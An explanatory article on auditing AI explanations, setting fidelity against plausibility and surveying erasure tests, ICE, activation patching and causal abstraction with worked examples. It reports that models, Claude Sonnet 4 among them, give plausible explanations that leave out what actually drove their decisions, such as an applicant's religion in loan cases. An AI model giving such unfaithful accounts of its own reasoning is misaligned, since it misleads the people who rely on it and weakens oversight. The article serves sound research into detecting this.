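# Auditing AI Explanations: Testing Fidelity and Plausibility Separately

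## What is an explanation audit, and why two scores?

Modern AI models compute their outputs through billions of numerical operations that nobody wrote by hand, and even their developers cannot tell from the numbers why a model gave a particular output. An explanation is any account of why a model gave an output, such as a ranking of input features, a text or a description of internal parts. An explanation audit tests an explanation and reports on its fidelity and its plausibility. Fidelity, which most research papers call faithfulness, is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible the explanation seems to people. The audit reports them separately because an explanation can have either one without the other, and evidence about one is of very little use in judging the other.

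### Three kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. In a fact-checking example about the Rodney King riots from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), the highest scores might go to "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Some methods compute the scores by deleting or masking one word at a time and measuring how much the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each word's numerical representation.

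A self-explanation is a model's own written account of why it answered as it did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the company's model, Claude. When asked how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, Claude described the standard method of carrying the 1. A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, is a similar kind of account, but the timing matters for testing because only text written before the answer can help produce it.

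Accounts of internal mechanism describe the computation itself. They refer to activations, which are the numbers a model computes at an internal point while processing an input, and often to circuits, which are small sets of components and connections thought to carry out a behaviour. In Anthropic's account of the same sum, two paths run in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other determining its last digit. This account doesn't involve carrying the 1, so the two explanations of the answer disagree.

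Accounts of mechanism need auditing too, especially when they read well. We can't assume that such an account is true and mark the self-explanation against it. Anthropic's researchers caution that their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what they see may be an artefact of their tools. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a sharper worry about a technique that turns activations into readable English. One network writes a short description of an activation, a second network tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards a close match. They argue that a close match shows the description has enough information to identify the activation, but the description could still be wrong about what the activation does.

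### Why one score will not do

The usual reference for the two definitions is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg objected that researchers conflated the two, often without stating which one they had measured. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge acts on a reason that played no part in the prediction.

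Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even knowledgeable people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with reasons written by human annotators does not test faithfulness either. Annotators record how the task ought to be done, and the model may do it another way, most obviously when it gets the answer wrong.

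Checking whether people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't measure its fidelity either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions improve. But the highlights have no fidelity, because none of them shows what the model relied on.

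People can also reject a correct explanation. Some image classifiers go by texture where a person would go by shape, so a correct explanation of such a classifier looks wrong to a person. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that this explanation will score poorly on metrics built on agreement with people, even though it describes the model accurately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, still list a "faithfulness–understandability gap" among the field's evaluation problems. Researchers often show that people can understand an explanation but give less attention to whether it is true of the model.

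### Fidelity as a matter of degree

Much of the early literature asked whether or not a method was faithful, and the answer was nearly always no. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive, because an explanation loses information by simplifying, so a determined critic will find some inputs on which it doesn't match the model. They proposed asking instead how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and over which region of inputs. An explanation method might be good enough for film reviews but useless for question answering, or reliable for one group of similar inputs but not for the next.

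The degree of fidelity is hard to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests then in use relied on three assumptions, and Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that none of the three holds for large language models.

- **Same predictions, same reasoning.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But one language model, given one prompt twice, can produce different answers and different explanations.
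- **Similar inputs, similar reasoning.** On similar inputs, a model decides similarly if and only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a language model's output, so "similar" to a reader may not be similar to the model.
- **Separable parts.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. But language models may go on predicting a sentiment after someone has removed every sentiment-bearing word.

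These objections are good, but they count more against careless testing than against the idea of fidelity. An auditor can run the unchanged input several times to see how much the answer varies without any edit, and can make irrelevant edits to see how much any edit affects it. On the third objection, Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if the answer stays the same after the words an explanation marks as important are removed, that is evidence against the explanation.

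### The loan example and the four combinations

In an invented case that later sections also use, a bank's model refuses an applicant a personal loan because of her postcode, but the explanation cites her income. The mistake would be the same in any of the forms above: an attribution with income at the top, a sentence from the model giving her income as the reason, or a diagram of a circuit with a component labelled "income".

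Varying the model's real reason and the explanation gives all four combinations of high and low scores, as a loan officer might see them.

| | High plausibility | Low plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| **High fidelity** | Income drove the refusal; the explanation cites income | Postcode drove the refusal; the explanation cites postcode |
| **Low fidelity** | Postcode drove the refusal; the explanation cites income | Postcode drove the refusal; the explanation cites the length of her surname |

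Plausibility depends on the audience, so a plausibility score is incomplete unless the audience is named. A lawyer who handles discrimination cases might find the postcode explanation entirely believable. Herrewijnen and colleagues give a medical example, in which a lay reader may find an explanation convincing because of its technical vocabulary, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning.

The surname explanation does little harm, since nobody will believe it. The postcode explanation is uncomfortable, but the bank needs it most because it reveals a fault in the model. The dangerous case is an explanation that cites income when the model relied on postcode. It reassures the loan officer, who then has no reason to look further, and it leads the applicant to try to raise her income when that will not help. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a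 hypothetical medical version. A model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and attributes the prediction to white blood cell count and serotonin levels, but it actually relies on the day of the week of the appointment. The physician finds the stated reasons medically plausible and accepts the prediction without checking it.

Language models may be especially prone to giving plausible but unfaithful explanations. Agarwal and colleagues argue that training on human-written text, and then on human raters' approval, pushes models towards explanations that read well, while neither stage rewards accurate reports of the model's computation. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that in high-stakes settings, a fluent but unfaithful explanation may mislead people more than no explanation.

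The ranking assumes that someone is using the explanation to judge the model. In another of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, a model has simply memorised that 5! equals 120. A student who asks why wants to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and would gain nothing from learning that the model memorised the answer. The two properties can also rise and fall together. *LExT* (2025), which scored models on medical questions, placed Llama and Gemma high on both and Phi 3.5 and Meditron low on both. Results like these make it easy to use one score in place of the other, a shortcut that harms the loan applicant.

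### Why watching is weaker than intervening

Suppose an auditor has only the bank's past decisions. People in poorer postcodes tend to earn less, so refusals will track income quite closely even if the model ignores income. An explanation that cites income would then fit the records but be wrong. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that A and B can be correlated because A causes B or because a third factor, a confounder, causes both.

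An auditor can separate these possibilities with a causal intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input or an internal state to see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. In the loan case, she raises the income on the refused application to a level the bank would normally accept and leaves everything else alone. The model still refuses. She then restores the original income and swaps the postcode for one in a richer district, and the model approves. She needs both changes because raising the income contradicts the explanation, while the postcode swap alone would show only that postcode matters, and income could matter as well.

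In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found a real counterpart to the invented model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of synthetic loan applications with identical financial details but a different sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model refused the first version, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the second, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same ratio. It mentioned religion in neither. Over 2,500 inputs, it approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped. An effect of that size means that other factors, presumably including the finances, determined most decisions. The stated reasons were incomplete, which is a milder failing than the invented model's, and this difference is another reason to score explanations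 by degree.

The same logic applies inside a model. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that internal features for Texas were active before it answered "Austin". Šekrst and Geld observe that, at that stage, the explanation that Claude had used those features to reach its answer was a hypothesis. It became a finding when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap could have shown the explanation to be wrong, because the model's output did not depend on whether anyone believed it.

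A model can contain information without using it the way an observer assumes. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports a case in models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A probe, a small classifier that reads information off the activations, identified the task with 100% accuracy, but intervening on the activations at a single position transferred the task 0% of the time. The task turned out to depend on many positions at once, so an intervention that has no effect may have been too narrow.

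Not everyone accepts intervention as the only standard. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) notes that geneticists learn much from correlations, such as the link between red hair and tolerance to painkillers, and argues that correlations deserve a similar place in the study of models. They do seem useful for forming hypotheses and for some kinds of prediction. In the loan case, income would predict refusals fairly well, but it would fail for a well-paid applicant from a postcode the model rejects.

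An intervention also supports only claims that match its scope. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three questions, from easiest to hardest: whether A goes with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B for this particular input. Evidence for an easier question does not settle a harder one. If a model refuses one woman's application, an average over thousands of applications does not establish why, and the result of re-running hers may not hold for other applicants.

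The last safeguard is to test the explanation on held-out cases, meaning cases that were not used to build, tune or select it. If an analyst chose "income" because it fitted two hundred past refusals, the auditor needs to test it on applications that played no part in that choice. Arcuschin and colleagues used 30 inputs per dataset to generate hypotheses about what might sway a model and between 766 and 2,500 to test each one. Their loan dataset holds 2,500 applications, so a test on 2,500 must include the original 30. This overlap hardly matters, because the 30 are about 1% of the total and the system that proposed the hypotheses never saw the target model's decisions.

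### What an audit takes in and gives out

An audit starts with a model, an explanation, a stated claim about what the explanation means, and a level of access to the model. The audit must specify the model's version, because an update can change the mechanism behind a behaviour and make the audit out of date. The claim must be specific because an explanation can usually be read in several ways. If a model refuses an application and the explanation is "income", that might mean that income caused this refusal, that the model generally gives weight to income, or that a higher income would have led to approval. Each claim needs a different test.

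The tests an auditor can run depend on their access to the model. An auditor only needs to submit inputs to change an application and read the decision, and Arcuschin and colleagues needed no more access than that. To test a claim about a circuit, an auditor must read and alter the model's activations, which Barez and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot do with deployed systems.

An audit produces two findings, each reported with its limits. For fidelity, the auditor reports which interventions she made, on which held-out inputs, and how often the output changed as the explanation implied. As Sun stresses, nobody can observe a model's decision process and compare the explanation with it, so every fidelity test is a proxy that rests on its own assumptions. For plausibility, she reports who judged the explanation, what they saw and what they thought of it, usually from ratings or user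 studies. For the loan refusal, she would report that the claim that income drove the decision had low fidelity on the applications and changes she tried, and separately that loan officers found the explanation convincing.

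## How does changing the input test an explanation?

In the loan example, the auditor tested one explanation by hand, changing the income and then the postcode. Researchers who work with feature attributions run similar tests on thousands of inputs, usually by deleting features. In an erasure test, they remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. If the explanation is right about what mattered, the fall should be large. In the reverse test, they keep only the top-ranked features and measure how much of the confidence remains.

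### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the two tests the names and formulas that most later work uses. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which annotators marked the words that support each answer. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer on the full input x, and let r be the words that the explanation picks out. Then:

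- comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)
- sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score is good. It means that removing everything except r barely lowers the predicted probability. Suppose the bank's model gives a probability of 0.90 to refusing an application. If removing the postcode lowers that to 0.40, the explanation "postcode" has a comprehensiveness of 0.50. If keeping only the postcode gives 0.85, its sufficiency is 0.05.

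The two scores can disagree for a good reason. For example, a model might refuse any applicant with either a poor postcode or a recent default. If an applicant has both, removing the postcode doesn't change the decision, so the explanation "postcode" gets a comprehensiveness score of zero. Its sufficiency score is perfect because the postcode alone is enough for a refusal. An auditor needs both tests to see that the explanation is accurate but incomplete.

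Most attributions rank all the words instead of selecting a fixed set, so DeYoung and colleagues averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also scored random rankings as a baseline. On a fact-checking dataset, random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.034. A ranking based on attention weights, which govern how much the model draws on each word, scored 0.037, barely better than random. LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs on many altered copies of the input, scored 0.212.

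*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several other definitions of fidelity, which are not equivalent. One requires the attribution scores to add up to the change in output between the input and a reference input. Some methods guarantee this by construction, so they pass automatically.

### Why deletion can mislead

The main objection to erasure tests is that deletion produces out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the model's training data, and models can behave abnormally on them. Examples include a review with half its words missing or a loan application with no income on it. The bank's model might change its answer because the form is incomplete, and the auditor would wrongly count the change as evidence for the explanation.

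Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the images, and the original classifier failed largely because it had never seen images like these.

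Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, share the worry but reject this diagnosis. They argue that, for any particular trained model, the change to the input must have lowered its confidence, since nothing else changed. A model that had been trained on damaged inputs might have behaved differently, but it would be a different model.

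One objection to erasure scores is that they depend on things readers don't expect. Suppose a developer trains a model to classify the sentiment of single words, and an auditor replaces each word with a blank symbol. The symbol never appeared in the sentiment data, so the model's response to it depends largely on accidents, such as the random numbers training started from. Every erasure score for that model compares its response to a real word with this accidental response, so people who read the score as a sign of what the model learned will draw the wrong conclusion.

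Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, describe a problem with deleting words that arises even when the model handles gaps well. Two reviews might differ only in their last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other. Deleting that word leaves identical texts, so the model must give both the same answer. That answer will match the original for one of the reviews, so a correct explanation will fail the test.

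### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is remove and retrain, or ROAR. For each explanation method, they rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top-ranked share with a neutral value, train new models from scratch on the altered images, and measure accuracy. A better method should cause a larger drop in accuracy. Several popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

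The test may be as responsible for that result as the methods are. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) attribute part of it to features with negative scores, which count as evidence against the model's answer. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so strongly negative features stay in the image and the new model can learn from them.

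The results changed when Cai and colleagues kept the top-ranked features and retrained on only those. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, consistently did best in their small-scale tests. They count this in favour of their version of the test because integrated gradients has theoretical support. That reasoning is partly circular, since the test is supposed to check the theory. In a later test on a larger image model, integrated gradients did about as badly as a random ranking.

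Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring an attribution map can improve its ROAR score. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet a standard blur improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. They argue that this happens because ROAR removes solid patches of the image when the map is blurred and scattered pixels when it is sharp, and removing solid patches removes more of the object.

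A more basic problem for an audit, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained model is not the one that produced the explanation. If the bank retrained its model without postcodes, the new model might learn to rely on income. Its accuracy would then show how well the remaining data predict refusals, which has little to do with why the original model refused this applicant. ROAR also scores a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot assess a single explanation.

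### Fine-tuning the model to tolerate gaps

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) change the model less in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune a copy of it by continuing its training on inputs with random parts removed. To test an explanation, they remove a random selection of its highest-ranked features, but never more of the input than the copy was trained to handle. Because the parts removed in training are random, they contain no information about any explanation, and the same copy can be used to test every method.

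To check their test, Zheng and colleagues took a good explanation and added more and more noise to it. This produced a known order from best to worst, which a sound test should recover. In one image experiment that removed important features, a perfect test would give a correlation of −1. Plain deletion gave 0.81 and ROAR gave 0.99, so both ranked the explanations largely backwards, while F-Fidelity gave −0.60. But on two text datasets with an older type of language model, plain deletion already recovered the order almost perfectly at each level of removal, so fine-tuning wasn't needed. The harm from deletion seems to vary a lot with the model and the data.

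Hase and colleagues trained the original model to tolerate missing words by adding a copy of each training input with at least half of its words removed. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points. Comprehensiveness scores fell by as much as 24 points for one method of finding explanations, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the scores.

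A developer can train a model on altered inputs and then deploy that same model, but an outside auditor usually has to take the model as it is. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore argue against using F-Fidelity for audits. They say a fine-tuned copy shows whether an explanation would be faithful if the model understood altered inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know whether it is faithful for the model in use.

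### Replacing words instead of deleting them

The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged and make the altered inputs less strange. An intervention operator is the rule for changing an input, such as deleting words or swapping in others. Hase and colleagues compared five operators by removing random words and measuring how much accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least when the words were hidden from the model's attention or replaced with the blank symbol. Setting the words' numerical representations to zero lowered one model's accuracy on film reviews by up to 10 points more.

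A second language model can also write natural replacements. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that results were consistent across different models used this way, but not across other ways of replacing words. Ge and colleagues search for a replacement that changes the tested model's answer, and give a better score to explanations whose features need only a small change to do this.

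In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 images and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. Among existing replacements, those that removed more information also made the images less like those the model was trained on.

A fair comparison also has to remove the same amount of the input for each method. In one family of tests, the chance of keeping a word equals its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher scores overall keeps more words and may look better for that reason alone. They correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words.

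### ICE: comparing an explanation with random words

Basu and Chakraborty's test, ICE, compares an explanation with random sets of the same number of words, using two operators. One deletes the words outside the explanation. The other replaces them with words from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that give away an answer.

The basic measurement is normalised score retention (NSR), which is the share of the model's original confidence that survives when it sees only the explanation's words:

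NSR = (score with r kept − score on an empty input) / (score on the full input − score on an empty input)

Subtracting the empty-input score matters because a model scores some answers higher than others even when the input is empty. An NSR of 1 means the explanation's words preserve the whole signal, and 0 means they score no higher than an empty input.

The auditor then draws 50 random sets of words and computes the NSR of each. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that score worse than the explanation. The p-value is the probability of scoring at least this well if the explanation were no better than a random choice. Basu and Chakraborty estimate it as (1 + the number of random sets that score at least as well as the explanation) / 51.

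In the worked example, the model gives the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment, and gives an empty input 0.50. The explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive".

| | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| NSR | (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79 | (0.61 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.39 |
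| Random sets beaten | 46 of 50 (92%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| p-value | 5/51 ≈ 0.10 | 17/51 ≈ 0.33 |

The 92% win rate on this one review is weaker evidence of strong faithfulness than Basu and Chakraborty take it to be. Four random sets did at least as well as the explanation, so the p-value is (1 + 4)/51, or about 0.10, which means a random choice of words would do this well about one time in ten. The review also has only five words, which form just ten different pairs, so the 50 random draws must include many repeats and probably the explanation's own pair. A win rate becomes informative when an auditor averages it over many longer inputs.

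Basu and Chakraborty used it this way in their main experiments. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: classifying sentiment in short film reviews, classifying sentiment in long ones, identifying news topics, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used up to 500 examples per task and kept the top 20% of words. Combining the models and tasks with two attribution methods, one based on attention and one on gradients, gave 56 configurations under deletion.

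In 18 of the 56, the average win rate was below 50%, which Basu and Chakraborty describe as worse than random. Fourteen of these were gradient explanations. In some short reviews, the gradient method ranked the word "a" highest, ignored every adjective, and beat none of the random sets. But six of the 18 had win rates between 47% and 50%, which are hard to distinguish from chance, and only two were below 40%. The threshold for calling an explanation faithful is also generous. An explanation needs a win rate above 60%, so it can lose to more than a third of random selections and still pass.

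The choice of operator, deletion or replacement, sometimes changed the conclusion. For Llama 3.2 on the sentence-pair task, attention explanations had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. Switching operators moved five of the 28 attention configurations across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. Llama's 44-point gap is an extreme case, since the median difference on the shorter texts was 1.7 points. On long reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, perhaps because the text left after deleting 80% of a long review barely resembles a review.

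Basu and Chakraborty also compared ICE with ERASER's scores on 120 configurations of reasoning tasks, where they removed steps from a model's written reasoning. An explanation passed if its raw ERASER score was above 0.5 or, under ICE, if its win rate was above 55%. The results differed in 53 configurations, and in 49 of those the explanation passed under ERASER but not under ICE. In one case, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of only 19%. Removing almost any steps would have hurt the answer, so the high comprehensiveness was weak evidence that the chosen steps were especially important.

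This is good evidence against reading raw scores alone, but it is a little unfair to ERASER, which set no pass mark of 0.5 and published scores for random rankings beside the others. ICE adds a second operator and a test for each input.

### Does fidelity belong to the explanation or to the test?

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that an explanation's faithfulness depends on the operator. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this dependence in its definition, which treats an attribution as faithful only relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. The attribution's scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the model's training must have prepared it for the altered inputs.

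One could reply that the model performed one computation when it refused the loan, and that the explanation either describes that computation well or doesn't. On this view, a disagreement between two operators shows only that the operators are faulty.

The reply is right about some cases. On GPT-2, a small early language model, attention explanations for short reviews had a win rate of 59.8% when words were deleted and about 13% when they were masked with a placeholder symbol. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the drop to degenerate outputs, since models of this type don't handle such symbols properly. We can learn almost nothing about the explanations from that result. Their replacement operator has a milder version of the same problem, because text like "gorgeous a seductive an" isn't ordinary English either.

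But some disagreements remain even when nothing has gone wrong. Picard and colleagues proved that the best attribution method changes with the replacement rule even for a linear model, which only multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For example, a model might compute 3a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 1. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 0.3 and setting b to zero lowers it by 1, so b looks more important. Adding 0.5 to a raises the output by 1.5 and adding 0.5 to b raises it by 0.5, so a looks more important. The whole computation is visible and both answers are correct, because the first test measures the effect of setting each feature to zero and the second measures the effect of increasing each feature by the same amount.

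The underlying reason, according to Hase and colleagues, is that a feature is important only by comparison with some alternative input. In the loan case, swapping the applicant's postcode for one from an equally poor area might change nothing, while swapping it for one from a rich area brings approval. The claim "the postcode mattered" is incomplete until someone specifies the alternative postcode. Once they do, the explanation's fidelity is a fact about the model, and a given operator for changing the input can be the right or wrong way to check it.

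A fidelity score therefore depends on both the explanation and the operator used to change the input, and some operators are better than others. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends that anyone who publishes an attribution state which output it explains, which features could have received a score and what stayed fixed, so that a tester can change those features and measure that output. The paper's own attributions beat random rankings on 91% of targets when the test deleted features and on 78% when it inserted them.

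Auditors also need to state the size of the pieces they remove, because it can change the result. Basu and Chakraborty scored how necessary a small DeepSeek model's written reasoning was to its answers on 50 arithmetic problems. The score was 0.13 when they removed single tokens (words or parts of words) and 0.80 when they removed whole steps.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend running at least two operators and treating the results as bounds when they disagree. This is sensible, but the truth may not lie between the results, since both operators could damage the input in ways that shift the scores in the same direction. It is better to choose the operator that fits the claim before seeing any scores. Picard and colleagues warn that a researcher could pick whichever replacement favours a preferred method. In the loan example, raising the applicant's income fitted the claim about income, whereas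 deleting the income field would have tested how the model handles incomplete forms.

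## How does changing the model's internal states test an explanation?

Changing the input can show that a postcode drove a refusal, but not how the model got from one to the other. An explanation of the model's internal mechanism includes claims about those steps, such as which components carried information about the postcode and what they did with it. An auditor who can alter the model's activations while it runs can test these claims directly.

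### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest change is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation with a fixed value. Zero ablation uses zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a model. Either value can put the model in a state that no real input would produce, as deleting words can.

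Ablation is also imprecise. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations reflect that the text is English, that it is about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Removing a component that handles any of these could make the answer wrong, so the auditor can't tell from a wrong answer which one the component handled.

Activation patching is more selective because it overwrites an activation with one that the model computed on a different input:

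1. Choose a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt that differs from it in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output moves from "Paris" back towards "Rome".
5. Repeat for other components.

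Both prompts are English statements about location, so the experiment finds only components that deal with the landmark. Pairing the clean prompt with an Italian translation would find components that deal with the language.

The usual score is normalised recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the same measurement taken on a different run. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris" is 4 on the clean run, -2 on the corrupted run, and 2.5 after patching one component. The recovery is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so this component restores three quarters of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

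Probabilities would be a less consistent measure, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But logit differences can make a patch look partly successful when it has restored nothing. In the example, a patch that simply broke the model, so that it gave both cities equal logits, would bring the difference to 0 and yield a recovery of 2/6, or 0.33. Checking each answer's logit separately exposes such cases.

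### Necessity and sufficiency

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments can give very different results.

Suppose one component of the bank's model detects a poor postcode and another detects a recent default. The clean application has both faults and the model refuses it. The corrupted application has neither and the model approves it. The results depend on how the model combines the two components:

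| Experiment | Either fault is enough for refusal | Refusal requires both faults |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one clean activation into the corrupted run (sufficiency) | The model now refuses | No effect |
| Copy one corrupted activation into the clean run (necessity) | No effect | The model now approves |

An auditor who ran only one of these experiments could conclude that neither component mattered.

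Real models contain this kind of redundancy. When GPT-2 works out which of two people in a sentence received something, certain attention heads, which move information between words, promote the right name. If researchers disable one of these heads, backup heads that don't normally do this job take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so disabling a component may reveal less than a third of its usual contribution.

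Sufficiency can mislead in the opposite direction. A component late in the model receives the results of earlier components, so restoring it restores those results too. In the extreme case, restoring the entire final layer always gives full recovery but doesn't explain how the model produced its output.

Evidence for a circuit is much stronger when several kinds of intervention agree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) looks for a pattern in which patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. It also recommends patching unrelated states as a control.

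An auditor can test a whole circuit at once by corrupting everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour persists. Causal scrubbing also replaces each component's activation inside the circuit with one from another input that shares whatever the component supposedly responds to. To test the explanation that a component carries only the postcode, for example, the auditor replaces its activation with one from another applicant who has the same postcode but a different income and different debts. If the decision changes, the component also carries other information that affects the decision.

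### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests a claim about what a component computes, which patching can leave open even when it locates the component. The auditor first writes down a simple causal model, which is a set of variables and rules for calculating one from another, and matches each variable to an internal state of the network. She then tests the match with interchange interventions. In each one, she runs the network on one input, the base, but sets a matched state to the value it had on another input, the source. She makes the same swap in the causal model. If the match is right, the network and the causal model should give the same output.

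Interchange intervention accuracy is the number of swaps on which the two outputs agree, divided by the total number of swaps.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, X + Y + Z. One hypothesis is that a certain internal state holds X + Y, and a rival hypothesis is that it holds only X. Take 2 + 3 + 4 as the base and 5 + 1 + 7 as the source. If the state holds X + Y, the swap replaces 2 + 3 with 5 + 1, and the output should be 6 + 4 = 10. If it holds only X, the swap replaces 2 with 5, and the output should be 5 + 3 + 4 = 12. Four invented swaps might turn out like this:

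| Base | Source | Prediction if the state holds X + Y | Prediction if it holds X | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 + 4 | 5 + 1 + 7 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 1 + 6 + 2 | 4 + 4 + 9 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 7 + 2 + 5 | 3 + 3 + 1 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 8 + 1 + 3 | 2 + 9 + 6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |

The accuracy is 75% for X + Y and 0% for X. In the last row, the network gave the same answer to the base as it would without the swap. The auditor needs pairs in which X + Y differs between base and source. Otherwise the predicted output is the same with or without the swap, and a state unrelated to the sum would pass the test.

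In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran this experiment on a small GPT-2 model they had trained to add three numbers perfectly. Up to layer 4, the model held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had added all of them. In the layers between, X + Y was the most accurate partial sum, but only partly accurate. They concluded that a single layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

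One of their results shows that a hypothesis can get a perfect score even where it is false. The hypothesis that a state holds the complete sum was 100% accurate at every layer, including the early ones, where the network had not yet added anything. The swapped state contained everything the network needed from the source, so the network gave the source's answer whether or not it had already done the addition.

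Pîslar and colleagues then combined several causal models, using each one for the inputs it fitted and a model with no intermediate steps for the rest. Assigning more inputs to the model without intermediate steps raises accuracy but leaves more of the network's behaviour unexplained. An auditor should therefore report both an explanation's accuracy and how many inputs it covers.

### The MIB benchmark

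*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding circuits and matching variables. The methods were tested on four language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with tasks that included arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and picking the right name in a sentence. Researchers can develop a method on public data and submit it for scoring on a private test set. For the name task, the private set uses names that don't appear in the public data.

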